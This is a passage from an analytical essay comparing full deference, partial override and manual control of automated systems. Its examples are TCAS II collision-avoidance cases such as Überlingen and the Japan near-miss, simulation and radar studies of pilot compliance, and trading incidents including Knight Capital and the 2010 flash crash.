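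A simple calculation supports the Swiss claim. The advisories came 36 seconds before the collision. An aircraft that responded after five seconds and then held 1,500 feet per minute would have moved about 700 feet, so two aircraft doing this in opposite directions would have ended up about 1,400 feet apart. The gap might have been smaller, because TCAS II can issue a gentler advisory once the separation is sufficient. According to the FAA, the manual supplement for TCAS gives 300 to 500 feet as the typical altitude change.

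The estimates below are inferences from the recorded heights and prescribed rates, not findings by the investigators.

| Tupolev | Boeing | Likely vertical gap at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs as advised | Descends as advised | 600 to 1,400 feet |
| Descends as the controller instructed | Stays level, with no advisory | About 1,100 feet |
| Stays level despite its advisory | Descends as advised | 300 to 700 feet |
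| Descends against its advisory | Stays level despite its advisory | About 1,100 feet |
| Descends against its advisory | Descends as advised | None: the aircraft collided |

On these estimates, selective override at Überlingen was worse than both full deference and full manual control. The loss was a mismatch loss, because the Tupolev's descent would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the Boeing's would have worked if the Tupolev had climbed.

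The table also shows that reversing an advisory can be much more dangerous than ignoring it. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing's descent alone would probably have kept the two aircraft apart. Germany's official handbook for pilots already warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, because the system may be coordinating with another aircraft without the pilot's knowledge.

Russia argued in its own statement that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, because they were on the same radio frequency as the Tupolev and heard the controller tell it to descend. If they had levelled off early enough, both crews would have departed from their advisories and the aircraft would probably have passed safely. BFU still judged that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly. The copilot wasn't wearing his headset at first, and the captain had to start an urgent manoeuvre alone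 when his advisory sounded, during the last second of the controller's first message.

Switzerland also wanted BFU to list the Tupolev's descent through its assigned height of 35,000 feet, at about 1,900 feet per minute, as another immediate cause. The collision happened 110 feet below that height. If the crew had levelled off exactly as instructed, they would probably have missed the Boeing, whose crew was following TCAS II, but only by about 100 feet.

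This comparison covers a single encounter and doesn't imply that aviation would have been safer without TCAS II. The controller gave his instruction 43 seconds before the collision, at least a minute later than he should have. If he had noticed the conflict another half a minute later, there would hardly have been time to resolve it manually. BFU assumed that the Tupolev's crew would then have followed TCAS II, because they kept descending only after the controller had told them to, so an even later instruction might have prevented the accident.

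### Causes beyond the cockpit

The BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against their advisory. It also named systemic causes, including night staffing in Zurich and inconsistent rules for using TCAS II.

Two controllers were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. The other was working at two adjacent stations, with separate screens and radio frequencies, because a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen airport. He was also trying to phone the airport, but technicians had switched off the main telephone system for an upgrade, and the backup had a fault.

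The same upgrade had disabled the visual warning of approaching conflicts, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He didn't know the warning was unavailable. Staff had not read the notices about the upgrade, which didn't explain its effects on their equipment anyway. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the conflict on their own screens and tried to phone Zurich eleven times but couldn't get through. An audible alarm sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

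Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), which the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol commissioned, puts more weight on preparation for the upgrade. Johnson argues that BFU gave little insight into the risk assessment that should come before such work. The review also finds that the Swiss organisations missed chances to learn from two earlier near-misses that resembled the events leading up to Überlingen. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the final report criticised the air traffic company Skyguide most widely, and Skyguide accepted that its training and safety management had not worked properly.

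The manuals gave crews conflicting guidance about which instruction took priority. The Tupolev's operations manual described correctly following controllers' instructions and keeping a visual lookout as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS II as an additional tool. It listed the response to a climb advisory as a recommendation, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS II a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow its advisories when they conflicted with a controller's clearance. Rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, left pilots free to use their best judgement.

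The crews' training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised advisories in a simulator, but the Tupolev's pilots had received only classroom teaching and practice in a parked aircraft. According to the operator, they had never had a real advisory in flight. The FAA account concludes that each crew was following the procedures it had been taught. That conclusion is somewhat generous to the Tupolev's operator, given the explicit prohibition in its manual, but it helps explain why the instructor did not think he was breaking a rule.

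The BFU could not establish why the instructor decided to keep descending. He may have trusted controllers more than TCAS II, or he may not have known that the system normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advice. The bureau found it understandable that he thought his decision was correct. He had an urgent instruction from a controller with a radar screen, and he didn't know that the Boeing's crew had just received an advisory to descend. The controller did not know about either advisory, and the Boeing's captain may not have taken in what the controller was telling the Tupolev's crew.

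### The near-collision off Japan

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided near Yaizu, south-west of Tokyo. Flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing, and Flight 958, a DC-10, was cruising. According to the FAA, a conflict alert warned the Tokyo control centre, but the controller confused the two flight numbers and gave the 747 an instruction meant for the DC-10.

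The controller told the 747's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS II advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's crew kept following the controller, while the DC-10's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended towards the same point. The pilots saw each other in time, and the 747 passed just below the DC-10 after an abrupt manoeuvre. About 100 people on the 747 were injured, but nobody died.

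If both crews had followed their advisories, the 747 would have climbed while the DC-10 descended. This would very probably have separated them, although the 747's crew would have had to reverse a descent they had just begun. The outcome under manual control alone is less certain. If the DC-10 had received no advisory and stayed level, the 747 would probably have passed beneath it. But the 747 was still climbing when its crew received the instruction to descend, so it had little time to stop climbing and descend far enough. The evidence that mixing advisories with manual control was worse than using either alone is therefore weaker than it is for Überlingen.

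The controller's plan and TCAS II would both have sent the DC-10 down and let the 747 keep climbing, but the mix-up of flight numbers produced an instruction that conflicted with the advisories. At Überlingen, however, the controller addressed the aircraft he meant to, and his plan would have worked if the other crew had not also descended. An instruction that contradicts TCAS II can therefore be dangerous whether it is a mistake or a reasonable solution.

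### Why BFU concluded that crews must obey

BFU concluded that the only procedure TCAS II allows after a resolution advisory is for the crew to follow the advisory without delay and then report the manoeuvre to the controller. Its main argument was that the crew may not have time to call the controller or check other instruments before acting, because TCAS II issues an advisory only when other protections, such as a controller's instructions, have failed or are not enough.

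BFU also argued that the pilot has no better information to base a decision on. On a dark night at high altitude, a crew may see the other aircraft's lights but can't reliably judge its height or direction. The aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 710 knots (1,300 km/h). At that speed, another aircraft looks small until the last few seconds, then seems to grow very quickly. The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but this didn't help them choose a safe direction.

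The other argument is about coordination: BFU wrote that TCAS II makes sense only if crews everywhere rely on it and comply. But the need for coordination does not by itself show that TCAS II should take priority. Requiring every crew to follow the controller and ignore conflicting advisories would also have prevented the Überlingen collision, since the Boeing would have had to stay at its assigned height. But that rule depends on a controller who notices the conflict in time and addresses the right aircraft. The controller at Überlingen was late, and the one in Tokyo confused two flights. TCAS II is meant to protect aircraft when controllers make such errors, so giving controllers priority would weaken it when crews most need it. The arguments about timing and information therefore matter as much as the need for both crews to follow the same source.

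In October 2002, before it had finished its investigation, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories even when a controller had instructed otherwise, unless compliance would be too dangerous. International rules now give advisories priority. In 2004 BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. It also recommended that aircraft send their advisories to controllers automatically, which would reduce the risk of a controller unknowingly issuing a conflicting instruction.

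### Cases selected by their outcome

Accident reports can't supply a failure rate. If the Tupolev had stayed level and the Boeing had passed several hundred feet below, the same failure to follow an advisory might have led only to a short incident report. The two cases also can't show how many collisions TCAS II has prevented, because the flights that avoided a collision landed normally.

Selecting cases by outcome also affects which kinds of override appear in investigation files. In both cases, a controller sent one aircraft in the opposite direction to its advisory while the other crew followed its own advisory. In the two-aircraft model, this pattern is the most likely to produce a mismatch, so it would be common among accidents even if it were rare among overrides. An override that saved two aircraft from a faulty advisory would be much less likely to prompt a major investigation.

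Chance affects which encounters with the same mismatch become accidents. The BFU wrote that chance decided the outcome at Überlingen once both aircraft were descending. If either aircraft had descended at a slightly different rate, the collision could have been a near-miss like the one off Japan.

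## Simulations and radar records of pilots who comply only in part

Investigators can only estimate what would have happened over Überlingen if the crews had acted differently, but researchers can simulate a million encounters at a time and directly compare how often different crew actions lead to each outcome.

### How researchers calculate a risk ratio

The standard result is a risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. *ACAS safety studies* (Carpenter, 2004) gives the example of an airspace with ten collisions a year. With a ratio of 0.1, one collision a year would remain once aircraft carried the system. Even if the system caused that collision, there would be nine fewer a year than before.

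Radar recordings contain too few close encounters for such a calculation, so researchers use them to build a statistical model of an airspace and generate as many encounters as they need. They simulate each encounter with and without the system and count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar (2006), in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, attribute any separation that small to luck and assume that about one in ten such passes would be a real collision.

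In the simulations, a standard pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. A non-responding pilot ignores the advisory and stays on the path the model assigned.

Simulating each encounter with and without the system also shows where the remaining risk comes from. Some near-collisions happen either way, while others, called induced, happen only with the system. Carpenter cites a study of European airspace that put the risk ratio at 0.033 when both aircraft have the system and both crews respond as intended. Induced near-collisions accounted for 0.022 of that, so the system's advisories caused two-thirds of the remaining risk even when both crews complied.

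### When one crew does not respond

In 1997 ICAO agreed limits on the risk ratio for three situations in which the crew of the aircraft carrying the system responds correctly. According to Carpenter, the ratio must be below 0.04 if the other crew also responds, 0.18 if the other aircraft has no system, and 0.32 if it has one but its crew ignores the advisory. The table compares these limits with results that Zeitlin and colleagues report for version 7 of TCAS II. MIT Lincoln Laboratory obtained the results from a model of European traffic and a model that ICAO had standardised.

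| The other aircraft | ICAO limit | European model | ICAO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the system, and its crew responds | 4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Has no system | 18% | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Has the system, but its crew ignores the advisory | 32% | 23.1% | 42.2% |

The exact percentages are uncertain. Lincoln's results for the ICAO model exceed two of the limits, although ICAO had based those limits on version 7 itself. For encounters where one crew ignores its advisory, a European team got 11.0% with the ICAO model, about a quarter of Lincoln's figure, and 19.0% with the European model. The US research organisation MITRE got 9.7% with a model of US traffic. Zeitlin and colleagues don't explain the differences.

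An aircraft whose crew ignores the system can endanger others more than an aircraft without it. The ICAO limits imply this, and Lincoln's results for the ICAO model agree, but the European model shows no difference. The likely reason is that the systems coordinate with each other. If only one aircraft has the system, its computer can choose a direction based on how the other aircraft is actually moving. If both have it, their computers commit to opposite directions, and the computer on the aircraft whose crew isn't complying keeps calculating as if the crew were about to comply.

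Every ratio in the table is well below 100%, so partial compliance is still much safer on average than having no system. But it is much less safe than full deference.

The same figures give a rough idea of how risk changes with adherence. Suppose both aircraft have the system and each crew responds with the same probability, independently of the other. If neither responds, the risk is the same as without the system. Lincoln's results then imply the following risk ratios.

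| Share of crews who respond | European model | ICAO model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 1% |
| 90% | 7% | 9% |
| 70% | 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 37% | 46% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Risk falls steadily as adherence rises, unlike in the five-state example, where following some of the advice was worse than following none. The penalty for mixing two plans (I in the earlier formula) is negative here, at about −0.56 for the European model and −0.17 for the ICAO model, if a risk ratio counts as a negative score. One crew's manoeuvre is often enough to separate the aircraft when the other crew carries on as before.

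The averages hide many encounters that end worse under partial compliance than they would with full compliance or without the system. The European team's run of the European model, with one crew ignoring its advisory, produced 45 induced near-collisions per billion flight hours. Lincoln assumed 300 near-collisions per billion hours without the system. If that figure applies here, induced encounters made up about 15 of the 19 percentage points of remaining risk. Full compliance leaves a total risk of about 2%, so at least 13 of the 19 points must come from encounters that would have ended safely under either alternative. This estimate is approximate because it combines two teams' results.

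These simulations may also understate how well manual control works, because the runs without the system do not separately account for crews who would have seen each other and turned away in time.

### Manoeuvring against an advisory

The Überlingen estimates showed that manoeuvring against an advisory can be much more dangerous than ignoring it, but Zeitlin and colleagues did not simulate contrary manoeuvres as a separate kind of response. Their non-responding pilots sometimes happen to fly against the advisory, so the averages mix dangerous cases with harmless ones.

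The closest they come is a set of encounters built to resemble Überlingen, in which two aircraft converge at the same height and one may manoeuvre against its advisory. With one crew not responding, the European team found a risk ratio of 15.9%, so the system still reduced risk on average. But this average presumably includes encounters in which, unlike at Überlingen, the contrary manoeuvre would have failed even on its own. Zeitlin and colleagues give no separate figure for encounters in which it would have worked, where partial compliance is most likely to be worse than both alternatives.

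An incident over France in 2003 shows another way a contrary manoeuvre can do harm. Eurocontrol's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) describes an Airbus A320 climbing at 3,300 feet per minute towards its assigned height of 26,000 feet, while another A320 flew level at 27,000. TCAS II issued an "adjust vertical speed" advisory, which meant slowing the climb to 1,000 feet per minute. The crew misread the display and climbed at more than 6,000. Their aircraft overshot its assigned height by 1,200 feet, and the two aircraft passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally.

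Simulations showed that if the crew had complied, their aircraft would have levelled off properly and the other crew would not have received an advisory. Without the system, the crew would presumably have levelled off at 26,000 feet as instructed, 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. The outcome was therefore probably worse than if the crew had complied or had no system. But this wasn't a mismatch loss, because climbing faster was a mistake whatever the other crew did. Version 7.1 of the software replaced the confusing message with "level off".

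By the early 1990s, deliberate contrary manoeuvres were bringing US aircraft with an earlier version of the system too close together about once a month, because one crew followed its advisory and the other followed a controller. Carpenter suggests that people took the problem seriously only after analysts showed that aircraft could also come too close when both crews obeyed their advisories.

Some pilots still followed controllers instead of TCAS advisories after the Überlingen collision. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of a Eurocontrol pilot survey, lists an incident over Switzerland in June 2011 in which the crew of a small jet followed a controller's clearance to descend while their TCAS advisory was to climb. They passed an Airbus A319 with a separation of 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

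### Detecting that a crew has not complied

A coordinated system can limit the damage from an override if it detects the override in time and changes the rest of the plan. TCAS II version 7 could usually reverse the two aircraft's advisories only once per encounter. The rule that prevented a reversal at Überlingen, where the aircraft stayed at nearly the same altitude, could also delay or prevent one in other encounters, a fault engineers call SA01. Eurocontrol's analysts had predicted it from simulations in early 2000, before the near-collision off Japan and the Überlingen accident.

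Zeitlin and colleagues estimate how often the fault occurred between two equipped aircraft. One major European airline recorded two such events in 14 months, or 4.7 per million flight hours. With so few events, the true rate could be from 0.57 to 17 per million. Their central estimate was one collision about every four years in European airspace.

Eurocontrol later reviewed 3.4 million flight hours of British and French data from 2009 and found two more events involving the same fault, plus two in which crews had misread an "adjust vertical speed" advisory. It estimated the combined risk from both problems at one collision every 7.5 years, compared with an earlier estimate of one every three years. That was still about ten times the tolerable rate for faults linked to equipment.

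The correction, which engineers called CP112E, is part of version 7.1. Each aircraft's computer now monitors the aircraft's vertical speed. If the crew isn't following the advisory, the computer predicts the aircraft's path from its actual motion instead of from the advisory. This makes the computer more likely to choose the direction in which the aircraft is already moving, so that the other aircraft can be sent the opposite way. The correction also relaxes the rule that prevented reversals when the aircraft were at nearly the same height.

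Lincoln tested the change on 250,000 encounters designed to provoke the fault, with one crew responding promptly and the other not at all. Near-collisions fell by 46% overall, but by only about 24% in the lowest altitude band. Advisories there come 15 to 20 seconds before the aircraft are closest, which leaves little time to detect that a crew is not complying. When the responding crew was slow, the overall reduction was only about 10%. In the two-aircraft model, a system that caught half of all mismatches in time would produce a gain similar to the 46% and still leave a substantial risk.

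In the broader traffic models, the change lowered the risk ratio when one crew ignored its advisory from 23.1% to 20.2% (European model) and from 42.2% to 32.0% (ICAO model). With the change in place, the risk ratios when one aircraft lacked the system were 22.1% and 26.2%, respectively. Ignoring an advisory was therefore slightly less dangerous than flying without the system in the European model, but still more dangerous in the ICAO model.

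Like the adjusted advice that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet derived, this correction accounts for the chance that people won't follow the advice they are given. The correction made almost no difference when both crews obeyed. Zeitlin and colleagues calculated that the older software would be preferable only if crews followed more than about 99% of advisories, a level they considered unrealistic. As adherence fell below that level, the risk of keeping the old software quickly rose to about seven times the risk of changing it.

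The correction still depends on the crew that complied following a second instruction that contradicts the first. *TCAS RA Survey* describes an incident in November 2011 in which a Finnair Boeing 757 kept descending despite an advisory to climb. The other crew had begun to descend as advised, and then received a reversal telling them to climb.

### The newer system, ACAS X

ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS II. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, research on it began at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in the early 2010s, when Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied decision theory to collision avoidance. TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, whereas ACAS X uses logic optimised by computer. In principle, this approach can treat a pilot's response as uncertain and choose advice that works reasonably well even if the pilot doesn't comply. *Collision Avoidance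 Systems*, a set of FAA slides (Maggard, 2023), lists a lower risk ratio and fewer unnecessary alerts among the benefits of ACAS X, but gives no figures for crews who ignore or reverse their advisories, so it is unclear how much better ACAS X copes with partial compliance than TCAS II version 7.1.

Airlines have been slow to adopt ACAS X. The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022, but Maggard reported in September 2023 that nobody had yet applied to certify the ACAS X version for large aircraft. European rules did not allow that version at the time. By April 2025, Eurocontrol's *ACAS Guide* (2025) listed it alongside TCAS II version 7.1 as meeting the European requirement.

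The US House of Representatives voted in April 2026 to require ACAS X on larger airliners (AVI-GO, *ALERT Act Passes House; Business Jet Operators Temporarily Exempt from Mandatory Retrofit*, 2026). The vote followed a collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025. In November, Funk reported that lawmakers had agreed on the civilian part of a compromise safety bill but had not yet passed the bill (*Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026).

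### How real crews respond

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), Michalski and Drozdowski analysed a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace for Eurocontrol. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, 1,032 of which they could assess. After eight seconds, crews were following 38% correctly, responding too weakly to 24%, exceeding the required speed on 5% and flying the opposite way on 34%.

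*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the international pilots' and controllers' associations IFALPA and IFATCA, cited the 38% and 34% figures and called the trend alarming. But the 34% probably greatly overstates deliberate reversal, because the method compared each aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed target without accounting for how fast it had been moving before.

Most advisories were instructions to level off. On average, aircraft were climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute when they received one. A standard pilot takes five seconds to react, which leaves only three seconds to manoeuvre, enough to reduce the vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute. The aircraft would still be moving at about 650 feet per minute in its original direction, so the method could count a textbook response as opposite to the advisory.

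Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method, which allows for reaction time and the aircraft's earlier speed. It counts a response as opposite only if the crew changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction.

| Advisory | Number | Followed, fixed target | Opposite, fixed target | Followed, adjusted | Opposite, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 3% |
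| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 353 | 42% | 41% | 65% | Under 1% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 406 | 44% | 42% | 61% | 0% |

Overall, the adjusted method found that 55% of crews were following the advisory after eight seconds, 31% were responding weakly, 9% were not responding and 1% were doing the opposite. The fixed method also gave better results with more time, counting 58% of advisories that lasted at least 16 seconds as followed and 11% as opposite.

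The adjusted method may err in the other direction. If a crew is already descending and continues after an advisory to climb, the method counts them as not responding, although the other aircraft may be descending too. The detailed results allow a rough correction for the 270 climb and descend advisories. In 12 cases, the aircraft was already moving the wrong way and the crew kept going or sped up. In one more, a level aircraft started to descend after an advisory to climb. These 13 cases are about 5% of the advisories, compared with 12% under the fixed method.

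In the two-aircraft model, crews who each reversed more than 5.3% of their advice did worse than unaided crews who failed 10% of the time. Real reversal rates may therefore be high enough to do harm in some kinds of encounter. The radar data can't settle this, because they don't show how the same crews would have managed without advice.

Under either method, crews correctly followed no more than about a third of climb and descend advisories. In the closest encounters under the fixed method, aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart when crews followed an advisory to descend, 295 feet when they responded too weakly and 60 feet when they did the opposite. But these averages come from only four, twelve and two encounters, respectively.

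The pilot survey suggests much better compliance. It drew 3,800 voluntary replies from 90 countries and covered the five years to 2017. About 15% of the pilots who had received an advisory reported at least one that their crew did not follow. Many of the pilots had received several advisories, and the analysts estimated that crews failed to follow about 11% of advisories.

Most of the gap between 11% in the survey and 62% in the first radar result comes from different definitions of non-compliance. Pilots report when they knew they had not complied. A crew that climbs too slowly, or starts a few seconds late, probably remembers following the advisory but falls short of the radar study's target. If only crews who didn't respond or did the opposite count as non-compliant, the adjusted radar method gives 10%, almost the same as the survey. The close match is partly chance, because the survey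 relied on volunteers' memories and included very short advisories that the radar study left out.

The reasons pilots gave also suggest that many overrides were deliberate decisions. In 45% of cases, pilots said they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. In another 15%, the advisory ended before the crew could react, and in 11%, the aircraft was close to the ground. The analysts thought that about 38% of the failures to comply might have been legitimate, but they did not count seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason.

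### Why so few collisions follow

Most advisories involve aircraft that would not have collided anyway. A typical level-off advisory occurs when one aircraft is climbing quickly towards its assigned height and another is flying 1,000 feet above that height. TCAS II reacts to the closing speed because it has no information about the first crew's intention to level off. If that crew levels off a little late, the aircraft still pass at a safe distance.

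Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,084 encounters with at least one advisory in nine million flight hours. At Lincoln's assumed rate of 300 near-collisions per billion flight hours without the system, that many hours would produce about three. By this rough calculation, only about one in 400 of these encounters would have become a near-collision without the system, and about one in 4,000 a collision.

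In 84% of the encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory, either because the other had no working system or because TCAS II withheld or delayed its advisory. There was then no coordinated plan to disrupt. A crew that ignored the advisory lost its protection, but no other crew was manoeuvring on the assumption that the first would comply.

The aircraft usually miss each other even when one crew disobeys and the system fails to reverse the advisories. Zeitlin and colleagues estimate that an SA01 event between two equipped aircraft leads to a collision about once in 220 cases. The aircraft may pass to one side of each other, or their vertical speeds may differ just enough to keep them apart.

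The most complete estimate that Carpenter reports includes both unequipped aircraft and crews who do not respond. It puts the risk of collision in European airspace at 30% of the risk without the system, including 4.5 percentage points from collisions that the system itself would cause. An earlier British study with a particular emphasis on human error estimated a total of 35.5%, but it did not cover encounters between two equipped aircraft.

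## Trading incidents: partial intervention in automated markets

The evidence from markets consists of individual incidents, because researchers cannot rerun a trading day a million times, as they do with simulated aircraft encounters. In some incidents, a firm's staff stopped part of a set of linked automated trades, and in others an exchange did so under its rules.

Full manual control is rarely realistic here, because people can't place thousands of orders a minute by hand. The practical alternative to leaving the machines alone is usually a full stop, in which a firm disconnects its system or an exchange suspends all trading. The comparisons below therefore mostly use a full stop instead.

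### Why automated trades depend on each other

Trading programs often hedge by making two or more trades at once, called legs, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on another. Many hedges involve exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares or bonds and whose own shares trade on an exchange. When a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, programs buy the fund and sell the basket. This arbitrage pushes the two prices back together.

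Suppose that in a falling market an ETF share costs $70 while the stocks behind it sell for $80. A program buys 1,000 ETF shares and sells the matching stocks short, which means it sells borrowed stocks now and must buy them back later. By the end of the day, the two prices match again, but the exchange may have cancelled the ETF purchase because its price was so low.

| Closing price | Both legs stand | Only the short sale stands | Only the ETF purchase stands | No trades |
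|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | +$10,000 | +$20,000 | −$10,000 | $0 |
| $80 | +$10,000 | $0 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| $100 | +$10,000 | −$20,000 | +$30,000 | $0 |

If the program keeps both trades, it earns $10,000 whatever the market does. Keeping only the short sale leaves it with an unintended bet on falling prices. If prices recover to $100, it loses $20,000, a worse result than keeping both trades or making neither.

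Unlike with the two aircraft, the penalty for mixing (I in the earlier formula) is zero in every row, as it is for separate tasks, because the total profit is the sum of the profits on the two legs. Cancelling the short sale instead would have left the firm with $30,000 at the higher closing price.

Losing a leg can still do systematic harm because trading firms care about risk as well as average profit. Suppose the closing price is equally likely to be $60 or $100, and the firm scores each position by its average profit minus half the standard deviation of that profit. Both legs together then score 10,000, making no trades scores 0, the ETF purchase alone scores 0, and the short sale alone scores −10,000. I is now 20,000, and holding only the short sale is worse than holding both legs or making no trades, even before the closing price is known.

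It also matters which leg the exchange cancels. If its rule cancels the purchases made at the lowest prices, the firm loses the trades that would earn the most in a recovery. This is close to selection loss, although the exchange chose which trades to cancel.

Trades within a single firm can also depend on each other. A program that splits one large order into many small ones has to keep count of what it has already bought. If the firm spreads the work over several servers, each server has to interpret incoming orders the same way.

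### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had filled each parent order. On 1 August 2012 the router ran out of control for 45 minutes. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

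The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for retail investors that day, and Knight had written new code to take part. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated an older function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades and did not retest the function. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after it had filled the parent order.

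The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information.

Staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

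| Code on a server | Flagged orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New | Arriving | The new function works as intended |
| New | Not arriving | The new function stays idle |
| Old | Not arriving | Power Peg stays idle |
| Old | Arriving | Child orders continue without limit |

The staff restored the old code but not the old stream of orders. The old code had worked with the old orders, and the harm came from combining it with the new ones. After the change, all eight servers ran the same code, but that code was incompatible with the incoming orders, which shows that making the parts of a system uniform is not enough to coordinate them.

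The 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of over $10 million for each minute the router was out of control.

The SEC concluded that removing the code "worsened the problem" but did not estimate how much of the loss the removal caused. If Knight had spread the flagged orders evenly over the servers, one in eight would have gone wrong before the removal and all of them afterwards, so the rate of new errors could have risen as much as eightfold. The added loss also depends on when staff removed the code and how many flagged orders were still to come, so the $460 million total can't be used to estimate the harm from the intervention.

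Leaving the router alone would still have been very expensive, because the eighth server was already malfunctioning. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the unwanted trades at once, though customers would have had to wait or go elsewhere and Knight would have had to sell the positions it had already built up. Removing the code was therefore very probably worse than either doing nothing or disconnecting the router at that moment.

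Staff had little information. Before the market opened, the system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders. They also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, which the SEC criticised. European rules now require trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

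Knight is a better example of a harmful mixture than of an override. Its staff were repairing software that had already failed, and didn't know which part was at fault, whereas the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen overrode an advisory that would have worked. The Knight case is good evidence that undoing half of a change can be worse than leaving it in place or shutting the system down, but it provides no evidence about people who reject some of a working system's decisions.

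### The cancelled trades of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, reported on it that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. They found that over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Some shares sold for a cent or less and others for as much as $100,000.

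After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, agreed to cancel these trades and let all the others stand. For a share that had cost $40 at 2:40 p.m., the cut-off was $16, so a purchase at $15 was cancelled but one at $17 was not.

This could break up a hedge, as the ETF example illustrates. A firm might buy a collapsing share at $15 while selling index futures to protect against a further market fall. If the exchange cancelled the purchase, the firm was left with only the futures position after prices had recovered. A firm whose program had bought the same share at $17 kept both positions and a large profit.

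The prospect of cancelled trades did harm before any were cancelled. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew during the crash. One reason they gave investigators was that exchanges might cancel some of their trades and leave them with only one side of a position. With fewer buyers, prices could fall further. The reasoning resembles that in Moulin and Vial's game, where players who foresee that others will override their advice stop relying on the device. But the firms also feared that their price data was wrong and that they would exceed their own risk limits, so it is impossible to tell how much of the withdrawal came from the fear of cancellations.

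The exchanges had two simpler options. They could have let every trade stand, but many of the worst prices involved retail investors who had left orders to sell automatically if a share fell to a certain level, and some of them would have sold shares in sound companies for pennies. Or the exchanges could have cancelled every share trade made during the crash. This would have removed both legs of a hedge between an ETF and its stocks, but a hedge between shares and futures would still have lost one leg unless the futures exchange had cancelled its trades too.

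Partial cancellation could easily be worse than either of these options for a firm that lost the profitable leg of a hedge. Whether it is worse for the market as a whole depends on how one weighs that firm's loss against the relief of the investor on the other side of the cancelled trade. Cancelling a trade mainly moves money from one party to the other, unlike a collision, which harms both. The clearest loss to everyone was the withdrawal of buyers, which came from uncertainty about the rule as well as its partial scope. Participants complained that the process for setting the 60% threshold was opaque, and in September 2010 the SEC approved rules that fixed the thresholds in advance.

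Cryptocurrency exchanges broke up hedges in a similar way on 10 October 2025, this time while prices were still falling. According to the data firm CoinGlass, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions within a day. Most belonged to traders who had borrowed to bet on rising prices and could no longer cover their losses. When an exchange can't sell such a position and its reserve fund is too small, it closes profitable positions on the opposite side, a procedure called auto-deleveraging.

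A trader who owned a token and had sold futures against it could lose the futures leg in this way, leaving only the token. The exchange's program accounted for the profit on the futures but not for what the trader owned elsewhere. The trader had already collected that profit, so the remaining token brought a further gain if its price recovered and a loss if it kept falling. The exchange's alternatives were also poor, since it might not have been able to pay the winning traders if it had left every position open.

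### The trading pauses of 24 August 2015

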